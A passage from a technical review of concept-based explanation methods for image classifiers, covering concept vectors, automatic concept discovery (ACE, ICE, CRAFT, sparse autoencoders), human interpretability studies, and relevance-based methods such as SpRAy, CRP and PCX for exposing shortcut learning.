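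This dependence is a problem for finding sub-concepts. A cluster of skiers might reflect their posture and clothing, or just the snow around them. Mikriukov and colleagues report that people clustered by activity, and they list background among the possible reasons. Distinguishing these explanations would require images that vary the scene while keeping the person the same.

Schwalbe and colleagues tested global vectors on such images. They cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other scenes, while the vectors had been fitted to unaltered photographs. The table shows how much higher or lower the IoU was on the original backgrounds than on random ones, averaged over the late layers of seven networks.

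| Concept | Net2Vec | Mean of local vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | +11% | +32% |
| Sheep | +18% | +39% |
| Sofa | +11% | +36% |
| Bottle | −18% | +24% |
| Chair | −17% | −46% |

For 16 of the 20 concepts in this experiment, the original background helped the mean of local vectors more, or hurt it less, than it did Net2Vec. The average change in IoU was +13 percent for the mean and +4 percent for Net2Vec. Averaging seems to keep much of what the backgrounds have in common. Some of the change may come from the pasting itself, which leaves unnatural edges. The same absolute change is also a larger percentage for vectors that start with a lower IoU, which may exaggerate the gap between the methods.

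Fitting all images together did not remove the dependence on background either. The IoU for boats was 38 percent lower among machinery than on random backgrounds with Net2Vec, and 43 percent lower with the mean of local vectors.

As a compromise for future work, Mikriukov and colleagues suggest pasting one object onto many backgrounds and fitting a single vector to all the copies. The vector would still describe one particular cat, but it would have to separate the cat from rugs, portraits and everything else. They expect it to give clearer sub-concepts but to be worse at finding pictures with similar surroundings.

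### Whether one image determines its vector

Schwalbe and colleagues defend fitting vectors to few images by comparing the number of positions with the number of weights. A vector typically has at most 500 weights, and each image supplies at least 16 × 16 = 256 positions. Ten images therefore supply at least 2,560 positions, or about five per weight. A local vector, which is fitted to a single image, may have only 256 positions for up to 500 weights.

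In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the imbalance is larger, with 512 weights and 14 × 14 = 196 positions. At least 512 − 196 = 316 independent changes to the weights leave the weighted sum at every position unchanged. Enlarging the grid to 100 by 100 pixels adds no constraints, because every new pixel is a mixture of the same 196 values. Neighbouring positions also tend to have similar activations, so the image constrains the weights even less than the count suggests.

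Suppose a layer has three channels and two positions, with activation (1, 0, 1) at the concept and (0, 1, 1) at the background. The vectors (1, −1, 0) and (2, 0, −1) both have a dot product of 1 with the concept activation and −1 with the background activation, so no mask of this image can distinguish between them. But the vectors are 51 degrees apart, and their dot products with an activation of (1, 1, 0) in another image are 0 and 2.

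Different vectors can produce the same mask for an image, and the training procedure determines which one is found. In the 2023 version, the loss includes penalties, and exactly one of the vectors with the same weighted sums has the smallest penalty. The 2025 version has no penalty in its loss, so the result depends on the starting weights and on AdamW's path from there. Starting every fit at zero at least makes the results comparable, since similar images then lead to similar paths. A good mask shows that the layer contains enough information to outline this object in this picture, but not that the individual weights have a unique meaning, because a large weight on one channel could be exchangeable for weights on several others. Pasting the object onto many backgrounds would leave fewer vectors that fit, because each copy adds new positions.

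### When the fit fails

Training sometimes produces a mask that does not overlap the concept at all, so its IoU is zero. Mikriukov and colleagues count these fits as failed. They tested four kinds of starting weights with the 2025 loss on 950 images from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects. The table gives the percentage of failed fits in the best and worst layer of each network. DETR is an object detector that combines convolutional layers with a transformer, ViT is a standard vision transformer, and Swin is one that processes the image in small windows.

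| Network | Weights start at 1 | Weights start at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 0.2–3.8 | 0.1–1.2 |
| EfficientNet | 2.0–16.1 | 0.7–4.5 |
| ViT | 1.7–17.0 | 1.2–10.2 |
| DETR | 0.7–96.6 | 0.2–1.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.0–73.2 | 0.4–22.2 |
| Swin | 3.1–58.1 | 6.7–96.7 |

Starting the weights at 0 worked best in most layers, and random starts usually scored between starts at 0 and starts at 1. The figures reported by Mikriukov and colleagues show large differences in average IoU in some layers, although they call the differences minimal and judge the starts by failures alone. In one late layer of YOLOv5, starting at 1 produced no failures but an average IoU of only 0.16. Starting at 0 failed for 4.5 percent of images but reached an average of 0.62. A mask that covers the whole picture never has an IoU of zero, so it counts as a success. With every weight at 1, the sums can be so large that the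 sigmoid is almost flat and training cannot change the mask, which would explain both the full masks in YOLOv5 and the empty ones in DETR.

These tests do not show that the 2023 version failed just as often. It also started at 1, but its penalties pull the weights down even where the sigmoid is flat.

At a resolution of 50 by 50 pixels, fits also failed more often in most layers. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that some small masks vanish at that size. A vanished mask would cause a failure in every network, but only 0.3 percent of fits failed in one MobileNetV3 layer at this resolution. Vanished masks can therefore explain very few of the failures elsewhere, such as the 52 percent of fits that failed in one YOLOv5 layer. Masks that shrink to a few pixels may explain more. At 200 by 200, DETR had no failures, but the computation took four times as long as at 100 by 100.

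Swin's shallow layers remained the hardest to fit. With vectors initialized at zero and at 100 by 100 pixels, fits failed for 97, 25 and 48 percent of images in the first three layers tested, compared with 10 and 7 percent in the last two. The first layer's average IoU was only 0.13 even on close-up photographs of capybaras, so small objects were not the main cause. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the problem to Swin's windows, since an object may extend over several windows that exchange no information until later layers, and the same channel may represent different things in each window. ViT, where every patch can use information from every other patch from the start, reached an average IoU of 0.65 on MS COCO in its first tested layer.

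The training causes some of these failures, though. In Swin's third tested layer, starting from random weights drawn from a normal distribution instead of from zeros cut the failures from 48 to 18 percent of images. So for at least 29 percent of the images, a vector that overlapped the concept existed, but training from zeros did not produce it. A failed fit in such a layer is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. Mikriukov and colleagues used only Swin's two deepest tested layers when they later compared local vectors with global ones.

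## The view that concepts should be discovered from the network's activations

A local concept vector starts from a mask, so someone has to choose the concept before the search begins. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, object that the list of possible concepts is endless, that labelling examples takes work, and that people may never think of the concept that matters. Their algorithm searched Inception-v3 for concepts and found that the most important one for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. A user who tested only "ball", "hoop" and "court" would have missed this, however good the vectors were. Ghorbani and colleagues then checked 50 training images of basketball and found a jersey in 48 of them.

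Researchers who take this view find concepts in the network's activations and name them only at the end. Like Mikriukov and colleagues, they build global concepts from local pieces, but their pieces are the activations of parts of images, and they use no hand-drawn masks.

| Method | Local piece | How pieces become concepts | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | image segment | k-means clustering | TCAV score |
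| ICE | grid position | non-negative factorisation | change in class score per unit of the concept |
| CRAFT | rectangular crop | non-negative factorisation, repeated in earlier layers | Sobol index |
| ECLAD | pixel, described by several layers | k-means clustering | gradient times activation on the concept's pixels |

### Clustering image segments

Ghorbani and colleagues developed Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which explains one class at a time. They took 50 images of the class and divided each three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, with an algorithm that groups similar neighbouring pixels. Large segments can contain whole objects or their parts, while small ones can contain textures and colours. They enlarged each segment to the network's input size, filled the surroundings with grey, and recorded the activations it produced in a late layer.

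K-means then sorts the segments into 25 clusters. It assigns each segment to the nearest of 25 centres, moves every centre to the mean of its segments, and repeats. ACE keeps only the 40 segments closest to each centre, so the clusters a user sees are much tidier than the original ones. Fifty images yield 7,250 segments, of which ACE keeps at most 1,000, or 14 percent.

ACE also discards rare clusters. For example, patches of grass from a single photograph of a police van look alike and may form a cluster, but they are not typical of police vans. ACE keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the images, if it has more than 50 segments and they come from more than a quarter of the images, or if it has more than 100 segments. These sizes must refer to the clusters before trimming. This rule can also remove a shortcut that the network uses in only a few images.

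The last step scores each remaining cluster with TCAV. For police vans, the lettering on the vehicle had a high score and the asphalt a low one. For carousels, the lights scored higher than the seats. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the classifiers in this step with differences of means and judged the faster version suitable for discovery too.

Ghorbani and colleagues also placed examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they tested, the network assigned more than 80 percent of these collages to the right class. For example, it could classify a zebra correctly from its coat, without the animal's shape.

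Segments placed on a grey background are unusual inputs for the network, a problem that Grobrügge and colleagues later avoided in HU-MCD. Two such segments could end up in the same cluster just because they have similar outlines. Clustering also assigns each segment to only one concept, even if the segment shows a wheel on grass.

### Factoring activations into concepts and amounts

Because ACE discards most segments, researchers cannot reconstruct the network's activations from its concepts and measure what is missing. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduces ICE, a method designed to make this possible. ICE runs whole images through the network and treats each grid position as a separate piece, so it needs no segments or grey filling.

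The activations form a matrix $A$ with one row per piece and one column per channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates it as a product of two smaller matrices,

$$A \approx UW, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

by minimising the sum of squared differences between $A$ and $UW$. Each row of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ lists how much of every concept a piece contains. The method needs activations that are never negative, which holds in most convolutional networks because they set negative values to zero.

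Here is a case with four pieces, three channels and two concepts:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&2&2\\2&2&1\\4&3&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\\1&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a person looks at the pieces with the largest amounts of each concept and names the first concept "wheel" and the second "grass". The third piece then contains one unit of each, since (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 1) = (2, 2, 1). Amounts cannot be negative, so concepts cannot cancel one another. This constraint tends to produce concepts that correspond to parts of a scene.

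The factorisation is not always unique. If the data contained only the last two pieces, where wheels and grass appear together, it could use (2, 2, 1) and (4, 3, 1) as the concept vectors and reproduce both pieces exactly. Each concept would then mix wheel and grass. Separating wheel from grass requires images in which one appears without the other.

Many networks average the last grid over its positions and then compute each class score as a weighted sum of the averages. For these networks, Zhang and colleagues calculate a concept's importance by multiplying its vector by the class weights, which gives the same result for every image. With class weights of (2, −1, 0), a unit of wheel adds 3 to the score and a unit of grass subtracts 1. The third piece therefore contributes 3 − 1 = 2, the same as its activation times the class weights. In earlier layers, a concept's effect varies between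 images, so ICE averages it.

### Crops and sub-concepts

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard et al., 2022) applies the same factorisation to rectangular crops, averaging each channel over the crop. Many networks are trained on crops, so these should be closer to the training inputs than segments on a grey background. CRAFT uses the images that the network assigned to the class, including misclassified ones, so it can be used to study mistakes. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. CRAFT traced the decision mainly to two concepts, which the researchers interpret as "dirt" and "ski pants". Ski pants are associated with shovels because people who shovel snow often wear them.

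They criticise ICE for treating grass at the top and bottom of an image as different concepts, but this does not fit the method as Zhang and colleagues describe it. ICE gives every position its own row but uses the same columns for all of them, so one concept vector can cover grass anywhere in the image. The objection would fit TCAV better, because its vectors have separate axes for each position.

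CRAFT's main addition is a way to divide a concept that people find hard to interpret. Towards the output, a classifier brings images of the same class closer together, so features that were distinct in earlier layers may merge. CRAFT deals with this in three steps:

1. It selects the 10 percent of crops that contain the largest amounts of the unclear concept.
2. It computes the activations of these crops in an earlier layer.
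3. It factors the new activations and obtains vectors for sub-concepts.

The user can repeat this in still earlier layers. The set of crops connects the sub-concepts to the original concept. The sub-concept vectors belong to a different layer from the original concept, so their average has no meaning in the original feature space.

To find the concepts in a new photograph, CRAFT keeps $W$ fixed and computes the non-negative amounts of each concept that best reproduce the activation. It can also draw a heatmap for each concept by calculating how the concept's amount changes with the pixels. This calculation requires extra steps because the amounts come from an optimisation, so there is no simple formula to differentiate.

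### CRAFT's importance score

Gradients describe only very small changes and can be noisy far from the output. Fel, Picard and colleagues instead vary the amounts across their whole range. They multiply each concept's amount by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuild the activation, and run the rest of the network to get a class score $Y$. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \text{all } M_j,\ j \ne i)\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

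The numerator is the average variance that remains when all the other concepts are held fixed. A concept that has no effect on the network's output has an index of zero.

For the third piece in the example above, the class score is $3M_1 - M_2$. The two terms have variances of 9/12 and 1/12, so the wheel has a Sobol index of 0.9 and the grass 0.1. TCAV would give the wheel a score of 1 and the grass 0, since a small increase in the wheel always raises the class score and a small increase in the grass always lowers it. The Sobol index measures the size of the effect but not its sign, so the grass would also have an index of 0.1 if it raised the score.

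The index also includes interactions between concepts. If the score were $M_1M_2$, so that each concept mattered only when the other was present, each would have an index of 4/7. The indices add up to more than 1 because the interaction is counted in both, so they are not shares of the prediction.

### Pixel clusters and rotated axes

*ECLAD* (Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022) finds concepts by clustering individual pixels. It enlarges the activation maps of several layers to the size of the image and joins the values at each pixel into one list. It then uses k-means to cluster these lists across all classes together. In a new image, the pixels closest to a cluster's centre form a concept mask. Each image passes through the network once, whereas ACE needs a separate pass for each of its 145 segments.

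To score a concept, ECLAD multiplies each pixel's activations by the gradient of the class score and averages the result over the concept's pixels. It does this for images of the class and subtracts the same average for all other images. A background that has the same effect in both sets of images therefore scores zero.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues tested ECLAD on six sets of artificial images, where they knew which features should matter. In one set, the class depends on whether the image contains the letter A or B, while a plus sign and the background are equally common in both classes. ECLAD scored the importance of features more accurately than earlier discovery methods and located them about as well. The test assumes that the networks learned to use the intended features, and the researchers chose very simple images to make this likely.

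Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, look for a better set of axes instead of clusters. They observe that few concepts apply at any one position in an image. For example, a patch of a red car is "car" and "red" but not "plane", "sky" or "white". Their algorithm therefore rotates the feature space so that, at each position, the feature values exceed their thresholds on only a few axes.

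Bau and colleagues found that a random rotation destroys most concept detectors. Doumanoglou and colleagues show that choosing the rotation carefully can produce more detectors, and the axes they found matched labelled concepts better than the original channels did. Because a rotation keeps the axes perpendicular, it could not contain both of Fong and Vedaldi's vectors for "dog" and "cat", which are very similar.

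### One problem with different constraints

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin et al., 2023) shows that most of these methods solve the same problem. They look for a *dictionary* of concept vectors $W$ and a table of amounts $U$ that make $UW$ close to the activations $A$. They differ in the constraints they place on $U$ and $W$.

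| Method | Constraint | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | each row of $U$ has a single 1 and is otherwise 0 | every piece has exactly one concept |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | the concept vectors are perpendicular | concepts can cancel each other |
| Non-negative factorisation | no negative numbers in $U$ or $W$ | concepts can only add up |
| Sparse autoencoder | a small network computes $U$, with few non-zero amounts per row | many concepts in total, few in each piece |

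With the wheel and grass vectors from before, k-means would have to replace the mixed piece (2, 2, 1) with the closer vector, wheel (2, 1, 0), which leaves out the grass. PCA can reproduce the data with the smallest error for a given number of vectors, but it finds the directions in which the data vary. If every picture of a dog shows the head equally clearly, the head adds no variation and PCA may miss it.

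On ten ImageNet classes in a ResNet-50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for non-negative factorisation and 0.66 for k-means. The share of amounts equal to zero was 0 percent for PCA, 44 percent for non-negative factorisation and 95 percent for k-means. (The paper describes these figures as the nonzero share, but k-means would then have the lowest value.) Fel, Boutin and colleagues prefer non-negative factorisation as a compromise because it reconstructs activations almost as well as PCA and allows a piece to contain several concepts.

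*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends the comparison to concept bottleneck models, whose concepts come from human labels. These models also add concept vectors in non-negative amounts, so each dictionary describes a cone, the set of all activations that such sums can produce. Researchers can then compare the cones of labelled and discovered concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders for image networks

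ACE, ICE and CRAFT usually find a few dozen concepts for one class. A sparse autoencoder searches for thousands across a whole dataset. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one on the activations of image patches in a vision transformer. In its usual form, such an autoencoder computes the amounts $z$ for an activation $x$ and minimises

$$\lVert x - zW\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1, \qquad z = \max(0,\, xE + b)$$

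where $E$ and $b$ are the weights of the encoder and $\lambda$ penalises large amounts, which pushes most of them to zero. Another version simply keeps the $K$ largest amounts. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, used this version with $K = 38$ on six vision transformers. They trained on about 1.28 million images and obtained 3,840 concepts for the smallest network and 7,680 for each of the others, ten times as many as the layer has axes.

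When there are more concepts than axes, the concept vectors cannot all be perpendicular, which makes the amount of each concept hard to compute. Take the concept vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and an activation of (1, 0), which is one unit of the first concept. Dot products would give amounts of 1 and 0.8, as if the second concept were also present. The encoder can learn weights that cancel this overlap when there are two concepts and two axes, but no linear weights can cancel every overlap when there are ten times as many concepts as axes. The threshold at zero still removes some of the false amounts.

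Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different concepts. To address this, *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each activation, much as CRAFT does for new images. Compared with the average of six kinds of sparse autoencoder, this method raised the agreement between runs by 17.6 percent for the concept vectors and 35.9 percent for the amount of each concept. These figures combine image and language models, so the gain for image networks alone may differ.

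The random seed can also affect whether an autoencoder learns a given concept well. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained each configuration with ten seeds on artificial data with known concepts. The seed made a substantial difference even when each concept was scored only by its best unit, although the general trends were the same across seeds. If one autoencoder does not reveal a concept, the network may still have it, and training another with a different seed could reveal it.

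Small changes in the training images can alter the dictionary too. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports this for large vision models and finds that older methods are more stable but reconstruct the activations less well. It proposes requiring every concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations. This prevents concept vectors from pointing where no image's activations lie, which can happen in an ordinary autoencoder.

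### Whether people recognise the concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues ran two tests with 30 people each. In the first, participants saw six images and had to find the one that did not belong. They were right 99 percent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 percent for concepts that people had labelled by hand. In the second, they had to tell four segments of one concept from four random segments of the same class, and were right 95.6 percent of the time. They then described the concept in one word. On average, 56 percent used the most common word or a synonym. Most people saw that the segments belonged together, but they agreed much less on what the segments had in common. The segments shown were the ones closest to the cluster centres, which makes the task easier.

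Zhang and colleagues set a harder task, similar to one Grobrügge and colleagues later used for HU-MCD. Participants had to match a highlighted area to one of five concepts from the same class, so someone guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The study had 157 participants in nine groups, one for each combination of three networks and three methods. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

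| Network and images | Non-negative factorisation | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74 | 66 | 38 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 63 | 45 | 40 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81 | 79 | 57 |

Non-negative factorisation was clearly better than PCA, but its advantage over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-v3. The k-means version clustered grid positions rather than the segments ACE uses, so this was not a direct test of ACE. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. In the first row, those who saw PCA's concepts were right half as often as those who saw the factorised ones, but both groups reported 78 percent confidence.

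Fel, Picard and colleagues asked 36 machine learning experts and 37 non-experts to pick out the one crop in five that showed a different concept from the same class. Experts succeeded 70 percent of the time for CRAFT's concepts and 75 percent for its sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance. Non-experts improved from 61 to 67 percent, which was just statistically significant. In a second test, participants chose whether a crop fitted better with the sub-concept or the original concept, and about three quarters of the answers favoured the sub-concept. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a smaller and more uniform group will usually look like a better match for one of its own members.

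They also tested whether concepts help people predict what a network will do. Participants studied some of the network's decisions with explanations, then predicted its decisions on new images without explanations. The table shows their accuracy divided by that of people who had seen no explanations. "Best heatmap" is the highest result among six heatmap methods. Each group that saw concepts had 22 to 32 people.

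| Task | CRAFT | ACE | Best heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.53 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Red foxes and kit foxes | 0.87 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Recognisable concepts are not always useful. CRAFT helped participants greatly on the husky and wolf task, where they had to discover a bias in the network. On the leaf task, it was barely better than a heatmap. On the fox task, no method helped, and participants who saw concepts did worse than those who saw no explanation.

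In a common multiple-choice test, participants see the images that activate a feature most and least, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. When Colin and colleagues replaced the most activating images with uninformative ones, participants still chose correctly 60 percent of the time for a ResNet-50, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They could probably rule out an answer without understanding the feature. The matching test of Zhang and colleagues may allow similar shortcuts.

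Colin and colleagues asked open questions about their sparse autoencoder features. Participants studied nine images that strongly activated a feature, along with heatmaps and an artificial image that activated it. They then either clicked where they expected the feature in a new image or described the feature in their own words. The analysis covered 377 people and about 13,400 answers. Each feature was among the three most important for the network's decision on at least one image, so the results are not about typical features. A click score of 50 is chance level. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions.

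| Network | Click score | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained with class labels | 86 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained with class labels | 80 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 80 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 80 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71 | 0.44 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.43 | 3.68 |

The four networks trained without class labels, which are popular as general-purpose image models, all had less interpretable features than the ViT-B of similar size. Their performance on other tasks did not explain the difference. Features that responded to a small area of the image were easier to interpret, but with only six networks, this pattern could have other causes. DINOv2 had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement, yet people were most confident about its features.

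### How many concepts, and what to call them

The user usually decides how many concepts to look for. ACE started with 25 clusters per class, and CRAFT used 25 concept vectors. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses 10 clusters by default and lets users change the number. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing the number by how accurately the concepts reproduce the network's predictions. But accuracy kept improving as they increased the number from 5 to 50, so the user still has to decide what accuracy is good enough.

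The choice of how many clusters to use affects what appears to be a concept. ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts, all with high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network distinguishes them or whether a single "ocean" concept would describe it better. With fewer clusters, the three might have merged, or one of them might have been grouped with the sky. CRAFT's recursion makes the choice less critical because users can divide a concept later, but they still have to decide which concepts to divide.

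Some concepts also have no obvious name. Ghorbani and colleagues occasionally found clusters whose members had nothing visibly in common, although these were never among the five most important for a class. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) includes a category for autoencoder features in which people can find no common element. Such a feature might be an error of the method or something the network uses that people have no word for.

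A name can also be wrong. Someone who sees nine pictures of dogs on grass may call the concept "dog" when the vector responds to the grass, and the answers about DINOv2 suggest that people might not notice the mistake. Researchers can check this by collecting new pictures of dogs without grass and grass without dogs, and seeing which activate the concept. This requires labelled examples again, but only for concepts that the search has already found.

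## The view that explanations should be grouped by what drove the prediction

Researchers who take this view start from the prediction. For each image, they compute the relevance of every pixel or channel, meaning how much it contributed to the output, and then group images with similar relevances. ACE and CRAFT instead find concepts in the activations first and then measure how much each one matters.

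The main argument for this view is that a channel can respond strongly to an image without affecting the prediction under study. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes four channels in a late layer of VGG-16 that all respond to buttons and keys. On a photograph of a remote control, their activation maps look similar. But the two channels for round buttons count in favour of "remote control", the channel for keyboard layouts counts against it, and channel 446 has no relevance. On a laptop, the first three channels have roughly the opposite effects. Channel 446 matters for "typewriter keyboard". Someone who compared only activations might think the four channels were redundant.

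### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Most of this research uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the score of one output and passes it back through the network, layer by layer. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the activation of input $i$ times the weight of its connection to $j$.

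Suppose two channels have activations of 5 and 1, and the class score is their sum weighted by 0 and 2. The score is 2, and all of it is attributed to the second channel, although the first is five times as active. If two pixels contributed 0.75 and 0.25 to the second channel's activation, they receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. The relevances in each layer add up to 2, apart from the effect of added constants.

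### Clustering heatmaps with SpRAy

An LRP heatmap explains one prediction, and nobody can inspect the heatmaps of a whole dataset carefully. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. SpRAy has four steps:

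1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same size, such as 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours and use spectral clustering to find groups that have few links between them.
4. Show the clusters to a person, who decides what each one has in common.

Spectral clustering stores the links in a matrix $W$ and computes the eigenvalues of

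$$L = D - W$$

where the diagonal matrix $D$ contains the total weight of each heatmap's links. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. For example, if heatmap A is linked only to B, and C only to D, each with a weight of 1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. A weak link of 0.1 between B and C changes them to about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. There is now only one zero, but the jump after the second eigenvalue still points to two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$ so that they could compare classes with different numbers of images.

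Lapuschkin and colleagues tested SpRAy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, with two classifiers. One was a convolutional network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises local image features without a neural network. The two had almost the same average precision for horses, at 81.6 percent for the network and 80.5 percent for the older classifier. But about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag near the bottom, and the older classifier relied on it. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, this classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it detected a horse. Removing the tag hardly affected the network.

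SpRAy found four clusters in the older classifier's heatmaps for horses. One highlighted horses and riders, another highlighted hurdles and other features of riding competitions, and two highlighted the source tag. The researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting individual heatmaps, so this result shows only that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. The neural network's heatmaps for horses formed a single cluster.

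SpRAy also helped reveal that the convolutional network used image padding as an extra cue for aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues had made the photographs square by copying the edge pixels outwards, which left plain blue strips above and below many aeroplanes. These strips had high relevance in one cluster of aeroplane heatmaps, a pattern the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. Replacing the strips with random noise reduced the aeroplane score more than any other kind of padding they tried, and adding sky-blue strips to pictures of other things raised it. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves.

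Heatmaps can also show that a correlation is misleading. Both classifiers recognised horses more often in photographs with hurdles, but the heatmaps indicated that only the older classifier relied on the hurdles. The neural network responded to the jumping horse and the rider's knees.

Later work has kept the basic method. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses the eigenvectors to draw a two-dimensional map of the images, so that users can look for groups themselves. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested SpRAy on handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red. The heatmaps formed two clusters, one for decisions based on colour and one for those based on shape. The study points out that Lapuschkin and colleagues never explained why they chose spectral clustering over other methods.

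Heatmaps show only where the pixels that influenced a prediction are, so clustering them can split one feature into several groups. The source tag, for example, formed two clusters because it appears in different places in portrait and landscape photographs. Clustering could also group two different features together if they appear in the same place, because their heatmaps would be similar.

### Following relevance through chosen channels

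Concept relevance propagation (CRP), developed by Achtibat and colleagues, separates features by channel. It runs layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) back to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of all but the selected channels to zero, and continues to the pixels. If two channels have relevances of 3 and 1, selecting the first gives a heatmap whose values sum to 3. For an image of a woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap highlighted mainly the head. CRP found channels for a red spot and black eyes there, but the most relevant channel responded to the dotted feathers on the body.

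Achtibat and colleagues interpret a channel by looking at the images in which it was most relevant, rather than those in which it was most active. In another VGG-16, they examined several channels that responded to a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The most activating images suggested that these channels detect white strokes, but the most relevant images showed that the network was using them to detect written characters.

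One of these channels, number 361, was also relevant to "whistle", "mop", "screw" and "can opener", whose training images contain similar watermarks. But the network also used it to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Deleting the channel would remove these legitimate uses along with the shortcut.

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether CRP helps people notice a shortcut. They trained two networks, only one of which had learned to use a black border around the image. Participants judged from explanations whether the border had affected the prediction. Each of the five explanation methods had its own group of 25 people. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the methods.

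| Explanation | Border affected the prediction | Border did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89 | 73 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 75 | 53 |
| Integrated Gradients heatmap | 54 | 50 |

CRP was the most useful, even though participants rated its explanations the least clear. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, although they did hardly better than guessing. However, all the participants knew that the border was the possible problem, so the study does not show how often people would discover a shortcut that nobody had mentioned.

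CRP usually treats each channel as one concept, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. If a channel responds to both clocks and cauliflowers, its relevance alone does not show which of the two affected the prediction.

### Prototypes for each way of reaching a class

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, combine channel relevances with clustering. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), adds up each channel's relevance over all positions, so every image has a vector with one number per channel. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to the vectors of each class, as Mikriukov and colleagues do with local concept vectors:

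$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathcal{N}(\nu;\,\mu_i,\Sigma_i)$$

Here $\nu$ is an image's relevance vector, and component $i$ has share $\lambda_i$, mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$. Each component stands for one way the network arrives at the class prediction, and its mean is the prototype.

For a new prediction, PCX finds the component that fits best and subtracts its prototype:

$$\Delta = \nu - \mu_i$$

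Suppose the prototype for flamingos in water has a relevance of 4 for "red" and 2 for "water", with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and the two relevances are uncorrelated. A new photograph has relevances of 2 and 5. The difference is (−2, 3), so the network relied less on red and more on water than usual. In standard deviations, the differences are −2 and 1, so the low relevance of red is more unusual. The likelihood $p(\nu)$ accounts for these standard deviations, and a very low value marks the prediction as an outlier.

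The prototypes exposed several problems in ImageNet. The most characteristic concept for "carton" was a faint Chinese watermark. Another group of carton images, far from the prototype, showed cats sitting in boxes, and the network had learned to treat cat features as evidence for a carton. This group got its own prototype when Dreyer and colleagues increased the number of components. Prototypes also revealed mislabeled images, such as tigers labeled "tiger cat" and buses labeled "passenger car".

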